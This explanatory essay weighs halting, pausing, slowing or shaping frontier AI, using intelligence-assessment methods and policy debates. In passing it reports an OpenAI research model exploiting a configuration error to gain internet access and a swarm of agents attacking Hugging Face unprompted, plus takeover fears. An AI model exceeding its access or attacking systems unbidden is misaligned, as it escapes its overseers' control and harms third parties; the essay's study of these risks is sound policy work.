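# Shaping AI Development or Halting It: What Intelligence Agencies' Assessments Show

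## Halting, slowing and shaping AI, and what an intelligence assessment is

Researchers and company heads warn governments that frontier artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, may become dangerous on a very large scale. Governments also hear, often from the same people, that rival countries will build such systems whatever anyone else does. A minister who believes both warnings has to choose whether to try to stop AI development, slow it, influence it, or leave it alone. One common answer is that nobody can stop AI, so a state should influence its course early, while it still can. That answer depends on a prediction about what other countries and companies would do, and intelligence agencies routinely make such predictions.

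Public figures took most of the possible positions on AI development within two days in September 2026. As Scripps News reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban AI that surpasses human abilities. Hours later, the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down, and urged governments to agree on safety rules.

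### Halt, pause, slowdown, shaping

People use "stop", "pause" and "slow" loosely, and some of their disagreement comes down to which one they mean.

A halt stops the development of AI beyond some level, by law or agreement, with no fixed end. For example, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's bill of September 2026, would ban developing or deploying any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban has no expiry date, but it would leave existing products alone. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar told reporters.

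A pause is a temporary stop with a stated end date or a condition for resuming. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI tightened its security, used teams of AI agents to look for ways out, fixed the ones they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's article *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

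A slowdown, which some people call "pacing", means deliberately developing AI more slowly without stopping. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave the word its current use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, but that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic later delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to a statement by Amodei that Common Dreams reproduced in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

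Shaping is government action that changes how, where, by whom or under what safeguards AI is developed, while development continues. In *AI*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Upadhyaya (2026) asks the United States and India to shape AI together. The two governments would set capability thresholds that trigger extra scrutiny, require safety tests for systems above those thresholds, restrict deployment in sensitive fields, and treat chips and data centres as strategic infrastructure.

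The four overlap. A pause whose condition is never met is in effect a halt. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had earlier proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, which would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. This is formally a pause, but Congress could leave the condition unmet indefinitely, and companies could meanwhile keep training models in their existing data centres.

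A slowdown can also include a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to build its successor. The law would also set safety thresholds, and a company that failed to meet one would have to stop advancing its models until it did. Yet in the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He presumably means a stop across the whole field, not at one firm that has failed a test.

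Legislators can also combine the options, as Sanders and Casar did in their bill. It would permanently halt development at the highest level of capability and pause work on less capable systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a measure of compute, the computing power that goes into a model. As The Standard explained in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system covered by the pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. After that, the bill would shape development by requiring companies to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. A government can therefore halt AI development above a certain level of capability and shape it below that level.

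### Who would have to act

Whether anyone can stop AI depends on who would have to stop it. Amodei's September 2026 plan has three steps, each involving more actors than the last. A single company can take the first step alone, companies and governments in democratic countries would take the second together, and the third also needs authoritarian governments.

A single company can stop its own work, as OpenAI did for 11 days, but it can't stop its competitors from continuing.

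A single state can forbid AI development on its own territory. A ban in the United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, would cover a good part of frontier development. The obstacle is political. Both versions of the Sanders and Casar bill went to committee and neither has become law, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), thought the proposal unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. People who say that the United States "cannot" stop AI often mean that it won't. But it also faces real limits, because American law doesn't bind Chinese laboratories, and no government can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published for anyone to run.

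A coalition of states could set common standards and limit how fast its own companies advance. Amodei concedes that some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. How much a coalition could slow down without falling behind its rivals depends on its lead time, the number of months by which its best AI is ahead of theirs.

A worldwide stop needs the consent of rivals and a way to check that they comply, but it may not need every state. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a 2025 workshop co-hosted by the Canadian government's Privy Council Office, Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that avoiding the worst global risks will probably take cooperation among all governments with jurisdiction over the most advanced AI companies. Only a small share of the world's governments fit that description, but they include the United States and China, whose cooperation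 would be the hardest to get.

Upadhyaya writes in her commentary that AI development "cannot be stopped" because the economic, military and geopolitical incentives are too strong, but she doesn't specify who would be stopping it. Her claim is a forecast about how rivals would choose if she means all the leading states together, but if she means only the United States, it is about what the US government is willing to give up, which could change. She adds that trying to stop would be neither realistic nor desirable. The claims that a halt is impossible, that it is unlikely and that it would be a bad idea are separate, and evidence for one may not support the others.

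### How agencies produce an assessment

The British civil service trains its intelligence analysts to start by finding out what the customer has to decide and why an assessment would help, according to the UK government's *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*. Staff then gather material and judge how far to trust it, and analysts work out how it fits together. The last step is the assessment, a reasoned judgement of what is true or likely to happen. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the British prime minister and senior policy makers, compares analysis to fitting together the pieces of a jigsaw, and assessment to understanding the whole picture when some pieces are missing.

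The Joint Intelligence Organisation often uses news reports and think-tank work in its assessments, and only sometimes uses secret intelligence. It also consults academics and private companies. This mix of sources probably matters more than usual for AI, because companies hold much of the knowledge about what frontier systems can do. Secret intelligence is more useful for learning what a rival government intends. The Joint Intelligence Committee, made up of senior representatives from across government, reviews and endorses each draft so that ministers receive one agreed view.

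### Words for probability, and confidence in them

Britain and the United States each give their intelligence analysts a fixed vocabulary for likelihood, known as estimative language. The British scale comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for the profession, and appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets common rules for the US agencies.

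| UK term | UK range | US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
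| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

British analysts use words because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The British and American scales differ slightly. An event with a 40% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one, so a reader comparing the two countries' assessments needs both columns.

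Neither scale has a term for impossible, so an analyst who follows the rules can't write that a halt "cannot" happen. The strongest phrases available are "remote chance" and "almost no chance", and both allow for a probability of up to one in twenty. If the danger is as large as some of the warnings suggest, a minister might want to treat one in twenty differently from zero. The scales also measure only likelihood, not whether a halt would be good.

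In practice, analysts follow the rules loosely. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments reports that only a tiny percentage used the American directive's framework. Analysts often wrote "likely" or "unlikely" without consulting the percentages, so the bands are best read as a guide to what an American author meant.

Confidence is a second measure, of how sound and stable the basis for a judgement is. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low based on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Suppose analysts judge it unlikely that a rival would keep to a ban on large training runs. They might have moderate confidence in this judgement if they had good sources on the rival's planning, and low confidence if they had only its leaders' speeches. The probability is the same, but the second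 judgement is more likely to change when new information arrives. Almost any judgement about AI must rate poorly on the third factor, because the technology changes so fast. Because readers easily confuse confidence with likelihood, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

British analysts attach these ratings to their key judgements, the main conclusions of an assessment, and briefly explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from. Under PHIA's common standards, they should also distinguish judgements that rely on available information from those that rely exclusively on assumptions. ODNI goes a little further, saying that analysts should state any assumption an argument depends on and explain what follows if it proves wrong. It matters a great deal whether a claim such as "our rivals will not slow down" is a finding from evidence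 or an assumption of this sort.

### Where assessment stops and policy starts

Intelligence analysts provide assessments, and ministers decide what to do. In the United States this division is a formal rule. ODNI forbids analysts to shape an assessment to suit a policy, or to let a preference for one influence their judgement, and a 2004 law requires someone to be responsible for keeping finished intelligence independent of political considerations. ODNI also expects analysts to address factors that affect opportunities for action, as well as threats, so they may tell a president how a rival would probably respond to an offer but may not advise him to make it.

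A feasibility judgement assesses whether a halt, pause or slowdown could be achieved and maintained. It comes very close to the line between intelligence and policy. Whether a rival would agree, whether it would cheat and whether anyone would notice are normal intelligence questions. But feasibility also depends on what one's own government would offer, accept and pay for, which is for ministers to decide.

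In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, an early authority on American intelligence analysis, discussed an estimate that had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". Kent wrote that either the answer existed and the analysts knew it imperfectly, or it was unknowable because the Soviets had not yet made a binding decision. In both cases, he thought, the analysts had to decide how likely the attack was and find words that conveyed it. A halt to AI depends on at least two undecided governments, the rival's and one's own. Kent's advice works for predicting the rival's decision but works badly for predicting one's own government's decision, because the people reading the estimate will make it.

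If American analysts told President Trump that a worldwide halt was very unlikely, mainly because he himself opposed international regulation, they might well be right, but he would learn nothing he could use. The reasoning could also become circular, with a government not trying for an agreement because its analysts call one unlikely, and the analysts calling it unlikely because the government isn't trying. British or Canadian analysts have an easier task, since for them Washington's position is a foreign government's policy.

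Analysts can avoid this difficulty by making a conditional judgement, such as how likely China would be to agree to stop if the United States offered to stop as well and accepted inspection. However, the British guidance warns against sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because "might" suggests a probability without giving one. An assessment that calls a halt unlikely without stating what it assumes about the government it was written for is hard to interpret, however good its sources.

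### What the public can see

Most intelligence assessments are secret. Outsiders see only those that governments publish or later declassify, and whatever officials mention in speeches and testimony, so what they see is not a random sample. According to the UK government, British Defence Intelligence posted President Putin's invasion plan on Twitter the week before Russian forces entered Ukraine in 2022, and continued to publish assessments to help explain the conflict. Agencies presumably also have a purpose for anything they publish about AI.

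Agencies probably publish some kinds of assessment more readily than others. An agency gains from publishing a warning that companies and citizens can act on, such as one about AI-assisted hacking. It has good reason to withhold a judgement about what terms on AI a foreign leader would accept, because publication could expose a source and weaken its own government's position in negotiations. So if the published record contains little on whether rivals would agree to a halt, this is weak evidence that agencies haven't studied the question, and no evidence about what they concluded.

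Meetings between officials and outsiders fill only a little of the gap. The Canadian workshop brought together about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that their report doesn't necessarily reflect the views of all the participants or their organisations. Readers can learn which ideas came up with intelligence officials in the room, but not which ones the officials believed.

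## The argument that what cannot be stopped should be shaped

Upadhyaya published her commentary in February 2026, as leaders met in New Delhi for an AI summit. She wrote that governments can either govern powerful systems early, "while leverage still exists", or react after they have lost control. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Strong economic, military and geopolitical incentives drive AI development.
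2. No company or government can stop all the others.
3. A government that tries to halt AI and fails loses influence that it could have used.
4. Governments have the most influence over a technology early in its development.
5. Therefore governments should start shaping AI now instead of trying to halt it.

Upadhyaya's conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that a failed attempt to halt AI development would reduce a government's influence over it. Otherwise, a government could try for a halt first and turn to shaping if that failed.

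### How strong the incentives are

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, makes the best case that states have very strong incentives to keep developing AI. They reason that no higher authority protects states from one another, so each state tries to preserve its relative power, and governments see AI as a route to military dominance. In their view, voluntary pauses by companies can't change this. Supporters of a moratorium often propose stopping once tests reveal a dangerous capability such as hacking, but armed forces want those capabilities. Officials who fear defeat more than an accident might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control of AI. By comparison, before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three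 in a million.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, thinks that people overrate such forces. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down or left alone because of worries about safety or ethics. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, even though it might have made them more competitive and they had no explicit agreement to hold back. Technologies can also be delayed without anyone objecting to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

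Most of Grace's examples are civilian, so they don't really address the point about armed forces. She does include nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, but adds that these may not be very useful. Her list shows that large economic rewards don't guarantee that someone will develop a technology quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about technologies that governments expect to decide wars.

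The incentives also depend on what governments do. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. He thinks that new technologies follow the money, and that regulation changes where the money goes by rewarding some uses and punishing others. Supporters of shaping have to agree with him, because shaping a technology mostly means changing its incentives. They must therefore believe that the incentives are weak enough for governments to redirect but too strong for them to overcome. Both could be true, depending on how strong the incentives are. Upadhyaya's evidence, such as more than $100 billion of private AI investment in the United States, shows that the incentives are large but not that they fall within this range. She also compares the most capable systems to nuclear technology, which governments have restricted heavily for decades.

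### Whether anyone can stop everyone else

Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that companies don't stop by themselves because, in any week that one holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. None of them wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that a slowdown would be safer. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

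This is good evidence against relying on companies, but we can infer little from it about whether a government could stop them. A law would bind every company in the country at once, so none would fall behind a domestic rival by obeying it.

The difficulty is greater between countries, because no one can pass a law that binds them all. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a treaty to fail if the parties can't check on each other, since each would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. They add that some states will break any treaty not backed by a threat of force. But they are arguing against a voluntary moratorium. They propose that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance, so they clearly think one state can stop another's project if it is willing to use force. Their argument doesn't support Upadhyaya's stronger claim that AI "cannot be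 stopped."

Governments can limit AI without force by controlling computer chips. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, noting that states that secured uranium could enforce rules, negotiate treaties and limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They also note that chip production is centred on Taiwan. When a product comes from so few suppliers, a handful of governments can restrict everyone else's supply.

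Some people who call a halt infeasible want to use this power. Amodei backs restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would also limit China's remote access to data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If these controls can hold China back for years, China's ability to carry on regardless is a weaker reason to think a halt is impossible.

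Still, chip controls fall well short of a halt. They restrain the rival but not the country that imposes them, and they probably make the rival less willing to sign an agreement with that country. Chips already sold are hard to get back. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of AI, who objected in 2022 that suitable chips were everywhere and that researchers kept publishing better algorithms. He expected that two years after one actor could build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others could too.

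The belief that nobody can stop AI may also be partly self-fulfilling, because governments that expect their rivals to carry on have no reason to propose stopping. Grace points out that if the United States would pass laws to slow AI but holds back because of China, then China is in an excellent position to propose a joint slowdown, because the Americans would accept.

In September 2026 neither government sounded ready for such an offer. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Both statements express unwillingness, so an agreement seems unlikely for now. That could change, and in the same month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China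 for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline requires far less of either side than a halt would.

The belief that AI is unstoppable may be self-fulfilling and still be correct, at least while everyone holds it. If one government stops believing it, that alone doesn't change the others' plans. It has to persuade them, and it may fail.

### What a failed attempt costs

How much influence people would lose by trying and failing to halt AI depends on how the attempt fails. In the mildest case, campaigners or politicians propose a halt and nobody adopts it. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected attempts to slow AI through regulation to fail because nearly everyone likes scientific research, jobs and cures for diseases. He also thought such attempts would lead AI researchers to see people worried about safety as enemies or Luddites.

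Grace replies that many AI researchers share the worry. The median researcher in a survey she cites put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. She adds that only one small community of safety researchers would risk valued friendships in the industry by calling for a slowdown. Other people could call for one too, including senators, who have few such friendships to lose.

Events since then favour Grace, although one recent case is thin evidence. Two months after Sanders and Casar proposed their ban, Amodei published his most detailed proposals yet for slowing AI by law. Common Dreams reports that Casar responded by renewing his call for a ban. The bill doesn't seem to have discredited milder measures, and it may have made them look moderate.

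A halt that binds only the more careful developers could increase the danger itself, as well as using up political goodwill. Grace summarises an argument by the writer Scott Alexander that campaigning against AI progress would mostly slow the United States, and that criticism would mostly discourage the companies most open to it. Less careful developers would then reach dangerous capabilities first. Amodei expresses a version of this worry when he says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

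A halt could also hold for several years and then collapse. If computing hardware kept improving in the meantime, developers might move very fast once they restarted. Grace mentions the related argument that going faster now might force slower progress later, and thinks it could go either way.

Governments can design the policy to reduce some of these drawbacks. For example, a law that took effect only once specified rivals had adopted a similar one would not give them the lead. The government would still have spent time and attention on it, but some of that work could go into building inspection systems that shaping also needs.

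### Whether influence is greatest early

The claim that governments should act early has a respectable history. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a government can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to say what needs changing. By the time the harms are clear, industries and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. People now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

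Upadhyaya relies on the Collingridge dilemma's point about control and leaves out its point about knowledge. A government that acts early has more influence but is also more likely to use it badly, because it knows less. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can correct once they have learned more.

Amodei also thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that trying to learn about AI's dangers from them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that researchers learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. On this view, the best time to slow down is fairly late, when there is something to study but before models reach critical levels of capability.

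Governments act slowly, so waiting for that moment is risky. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In four years, AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A government that waits to understand the danger before drafting rules may finish them too late. It probably makes sense to start early on measures that would help whatever the danger turns out to be, such as hiring technical staff and requiring companies to report incidents.

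None of this favours shaping over a halt. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an economy could become so dependent on AI that switching it off would destroy people's livelihoods, and how armed forces could become dependent in the same way. Such dependence is an extreme form of Collingridge's problem, and it makes a late halt much harder than an early one. So if influence is greatest early, governments have a reason to act quickly, whichever policy they prefer.

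### Whether shaping would work

Even if all four premises are true, governments should choose shaping only if it does some good. Upadhyaya says that adversaries "will not slow down", but then they also have little reason to adopt the safety tests she proposes. Testing in the United States would reduce the risk from systems built there, which may be most of the risk if American companies stay well ahead. But a rival's untested system could still cause harm across borders.

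Upadhyaya's proposals also conflict with each other. She wants governments to protect innovation in open-weight models, because it spreads research and reduces dependence on a few closed systems. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so governments would lose most of the leverage she wants them to use early.

Some kinds of shaping need no cooperation from rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For instance, a government could pay for better protective equipment against engineered viruses, or for AI tools that repair software before attackers find its flaws. These defences would work against criminals and rival states as well as accidents.

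The principle can help even if nobody can stop a technology for good. Grace quotes Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific effort effectively ceases. The conjecture doesn't specify the order in which these capabilities will arrive. A world is much safer if it develops a broad defence against viruses ten years before anyone can easily design a deadly one than if it does so ten years after.

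In *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang make a similar argument about American policy. They write that AI won't automatically solve the most important problems first or neutralise the risks it creates, so the United States should shape its progress. Their essay introduces a collection of proposals for speeding up the use of AI in science and security.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments let defensive technologies spread widely and restrict those that favour attackers and could cause catastrophic harm. But it is difficult to work out which technologies are defensive, because an AI system that helps design vaccines may also help design viruses. Defences can also take a long time to arrive. Operators of power grids and water systems sometimes leave known software flaws unrepaired for years or decades, partly because their systems have to run without interruption, and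 many viruses still have no cure. If dangerous uses advance quickly enough, defences may not catch up even with more spending.

Bostrom's principle also calls for slowing dangerous technologies down. Grace lists differential development among the ways to slow AI, and she gives the example of moving money and people from building large, poorly understood models to research on understanding them. A government that followed the whole principle would both shape AI and slow parts of it.

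### What delay is worth

Upadhyaya treats the choice as one between stopping AI and steering it, which leaves out the value of delay. Grace argues that delay is worthwhile, though some people call it futile because dangerous AI would arrive a few years later anyway. She points out that a one-year delay gives the world's eight billion people another year each, and that it would matter even if only a tiny part of that time went into useful safety work. Relations between countries can change within a year, which might allow an agreement that is impossible today. Public opinion can also shift very fast, as it did in February 2020 when Covid spread, and people who have gained one year may find support for more. She suspects that regulation and public distaste often slow technologies by much more than a year or two.

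The harder the safety problem is, the longer a delay would have to be to make a difference. Amodei believes that one or two extra years, spent on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. People who think the problem is much harder want far longer. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that restraint by the leading developers would only postpone disaster unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. He and Nate Soares have since argued for roughly that, a worldwide halt, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they both work, has drafted a treaty to bring one about. Yudkowsky evidently concluded that governments should try even though he doubted that a halt was achievable.

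A two-year delay could also be fatal for people who are ill now. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Grace accepts that delay may mean missing out on benefits in our lifetimes, but thinks narrower systems built with existing techniques could still help a lot with medicine. How much harm a slowdown would do therefore depends on how many of the hoped-for cures require more capable AI, which nobody knows.

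### Slowing without stopping

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the American frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its central request, quoted in Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, was for the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools ..." automated AI development. The signatories were asking for the means to slow down later if necessary, which can appeal both to people who expect to need a slowdown and to people who only want the option.

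Fist and Khan think the letter rests on three unstated claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. They find support for rapid automation. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated with a simple model that AI would perform over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Fist and Khan are less sure how much automation would speed up progress, since shortages of compute or diminishing returns could keep progress near its current rate.

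In September Amodei went further and said companies should slow down now. One reason was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

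The law he proposed in November would require safety to keep up with capability. According to Diario TI, he prefers this to a cap on computing power, and wants a qualified agency to set the capability thresholds. He suggests no values for them, so it is hard to say how much the law would slow developers down. The agency could set the thresholds strictly enough to nearly halt development, or so loosely that it never blocks a model.

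It is also unclear what kind of pause Amodei is rejecting. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Zvi thinks that Amodei's worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause that China doesn't join. Amodei's other two objections, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would count against even a worldwide pause. Zvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties took part. This is a useful question to ask anyone who says that AI can't be stopped, because the answer shows whether they would want to stop it if they could.

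Karpf objects to Amodei making the proposal, because his company is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that the industry should regulate itself. This is a fair reason to prefer rules that governments write and enforce, and Amodei himself now asks for binding law. But it doesn't show that a slowdown is a bad idea.

Supporters of pacing don't all want to slow the same thing. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect against misuse by customers but do little about accidents inside the companies. It would also widen the gap between the AI that companies have and the AI available to everyone else, which Fist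 and Khan consider a danger in itself.

The Institute for Progress, the American think tank where Fist and Khan work, proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and set thresholds based on careful analysis. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. The company could use those resources to make further automation safer or to spread the benefits of existing AI.

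Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the pacing they favour will be impossible later without preparation now. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they look for preparations that take little money or effort, or that bring clear benefits even if the danger never appears. Their recommendations include more openness about automated research inside companies, better ways for countries that distrust each other to verify an agreement, and defences against AI-driven disruption. They reject measures that would put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

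This is a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma, because governments would build the means of control early and postpone the expensive decision until they knew more. But much of the best information about automated research stays inside the companies, so officials might not notice that a company had crossed a threshold. If automation did speed up progress sharply, they would also have little time to react when they found out. The proposal also calls for extending the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power, but this may make China less willing to cooperate.

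### An invented example

Whether governments should attempt a halt that will probably fail depends on how much a halt would achieve, as well as how likely it is. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if governments do nothing. A successful halt would cut the risk by 15 percentage points, to 5%, while successful shaping would cut it by 4 points, to 16%. Suppose also that a halt has a 10% chance of succeeding and shaping has a 50% chance.

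The expected cut is the chance of success multiplied by the size of the cut. For a halt it is 10% of 15 points, or 1.5 points, and for shaping it is 50% of 4 points, or 2.0 points. Shaping's expected cut is only 0.5 points larger, even though shaping is five times as likely to work. The two would be equal if a halt had about a 13% chance of success.

The calculation so far assumes that a failed halt adds no risk. If a failed attempt adds one point of risk, perhaps because careful developers stopped while others carried on, the 90% chance of failure lowers the expected cut in risk by 0.9 points, to 0.6. The halt would then need about a 19% chance of success to match shaping.

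These figures also assume that a government that tries and fails to halt AI development does nothing afterwards. It could still turn to shaping, although the failed attempt might have made shaping less likely to work.

| Policy | Expected cut in risk if a halt has a 10% chance | Chance of a halt needed to match shaping alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping alone | 2.0 points | |
| Halt alone, failure costs nothing | 1.5 points | about 13% |
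| Halt alone, failure adds 1 point of risk | 0.6 points | about 19% |
| Halt alone, failure adds 2 points of risk | −0.3 points (risk rises) | about 24% |
| Halt, then shaping with a 50% chance | 3.3 points | 0% |
| Halt, then shaping with a 25% chance | 2.4 points | about 7% |
| Halt, then shaping with a 10% chance | 1.9 points | about 11% |

With these numbers, trying for a halt first is better unless a failed attempt badly damages what comes after. If failure adds no risk of its own, shaping alone is better only if a failed attempt would cut the chance of successful shaping from 50% to below about 14%. The argument for shaping therefore relies heavily on the claim that failed attempts do serious damage, which its supporters rarely defend in detail.

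The calculation leaves out the benefits of AI that would be lost under a halt. Someone who values those benefits highly would want a better chance of success before attempting one. The calculation also treats each policy as either working or failing, but a halt might hold for five years, and shaping might work only in some countries.

Even so, the example shows that calling a halt "unlikely" does little to settle which policy is better. If a failed halt does no harm, the invented figures make a halt-only policy worse than shaping at a 10% chance of success and better at 15%. British analysts would call both chances "highly unlikely", and American analysts would call both "very unlikely".

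## What agencies' written assessments say about AI and about slowing it

The 10% chance that a halt would succeed in that example was invented. A government facing the real choice would want an estimate from its own analysts, and outsiders would look for one in what intelligence and security agencies publish.

Between December 2024 and September 2026, American, Dutch and allied agencies published four documents that deal with AI. They make forecasts about hacking, China's ambitions and the pace of progress, but none of their main judgements is about whether governments could halt or slow AI. They do report relevant facts, some of which count against the claim that nobody can slow AI.

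### China's aims in the American threat assessment

US law requires the intelligence agencies to report every year on worldwide threats. The latest report, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), draws on information up to 14 March 2026. The National Intelligence Council, the part of ODNI that coordinates analysis across the agencies, prepared it for policymakers, the armed forces, the police, Congress and the public. The report deals mainly with threats in the coming year and has about a page on AI.

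ODNI calls China the most capable competitor in AI and writes that China aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. It uses no probability word for either statement. According to Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US*, the agencies wrote in 2025 that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. On the American scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of 95–99%. The new wording probably doesn't reflect a change of view, because the Chinese government announced a 2030 goal in 2017.

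Both versions describe what China wants, but they don't assess whether it will succeed or what it would accept in return for slowing down. A country can aim to lead in a technology and still agree to limit it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles.

The word "slowing" appears once in the AI section, where ODNI writes that generative AI has sparked "global interest in AI that shows no signs of slowing". The remark describes interest in early 2026. Someone who believes that AI is unstoppable could quote it, but it doesn't indicate how companies would respond if governments tried to slow them down.

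Some of ODNI's other statements sound more like advice than estimates. It says that human control of AI is essential and that engineers should reduce the risks of autonomous systems before anyone deploys them widely. These statements are phrased in terms of shaping AI, but a supporter of a halt could agree with all of them.

ODNI also writes that America's leading position is driving other powers to build competitive AI industries. If this is right, rivals are responding partly to the United States, and their pace might change if it slowed down. They might feel less pressure or see a chance to overtake. ODNI doesn't discuss which is more likely.

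ODNI notes that only a few regions develop and make advanced chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as an opportunity for a handful of governments to control the supply. ODNI instead concludes that the United States, China and others now want to make these chips at home. It also says China is speeding up its efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI. Any control current suppliers have over chips may therefore weaken over time.

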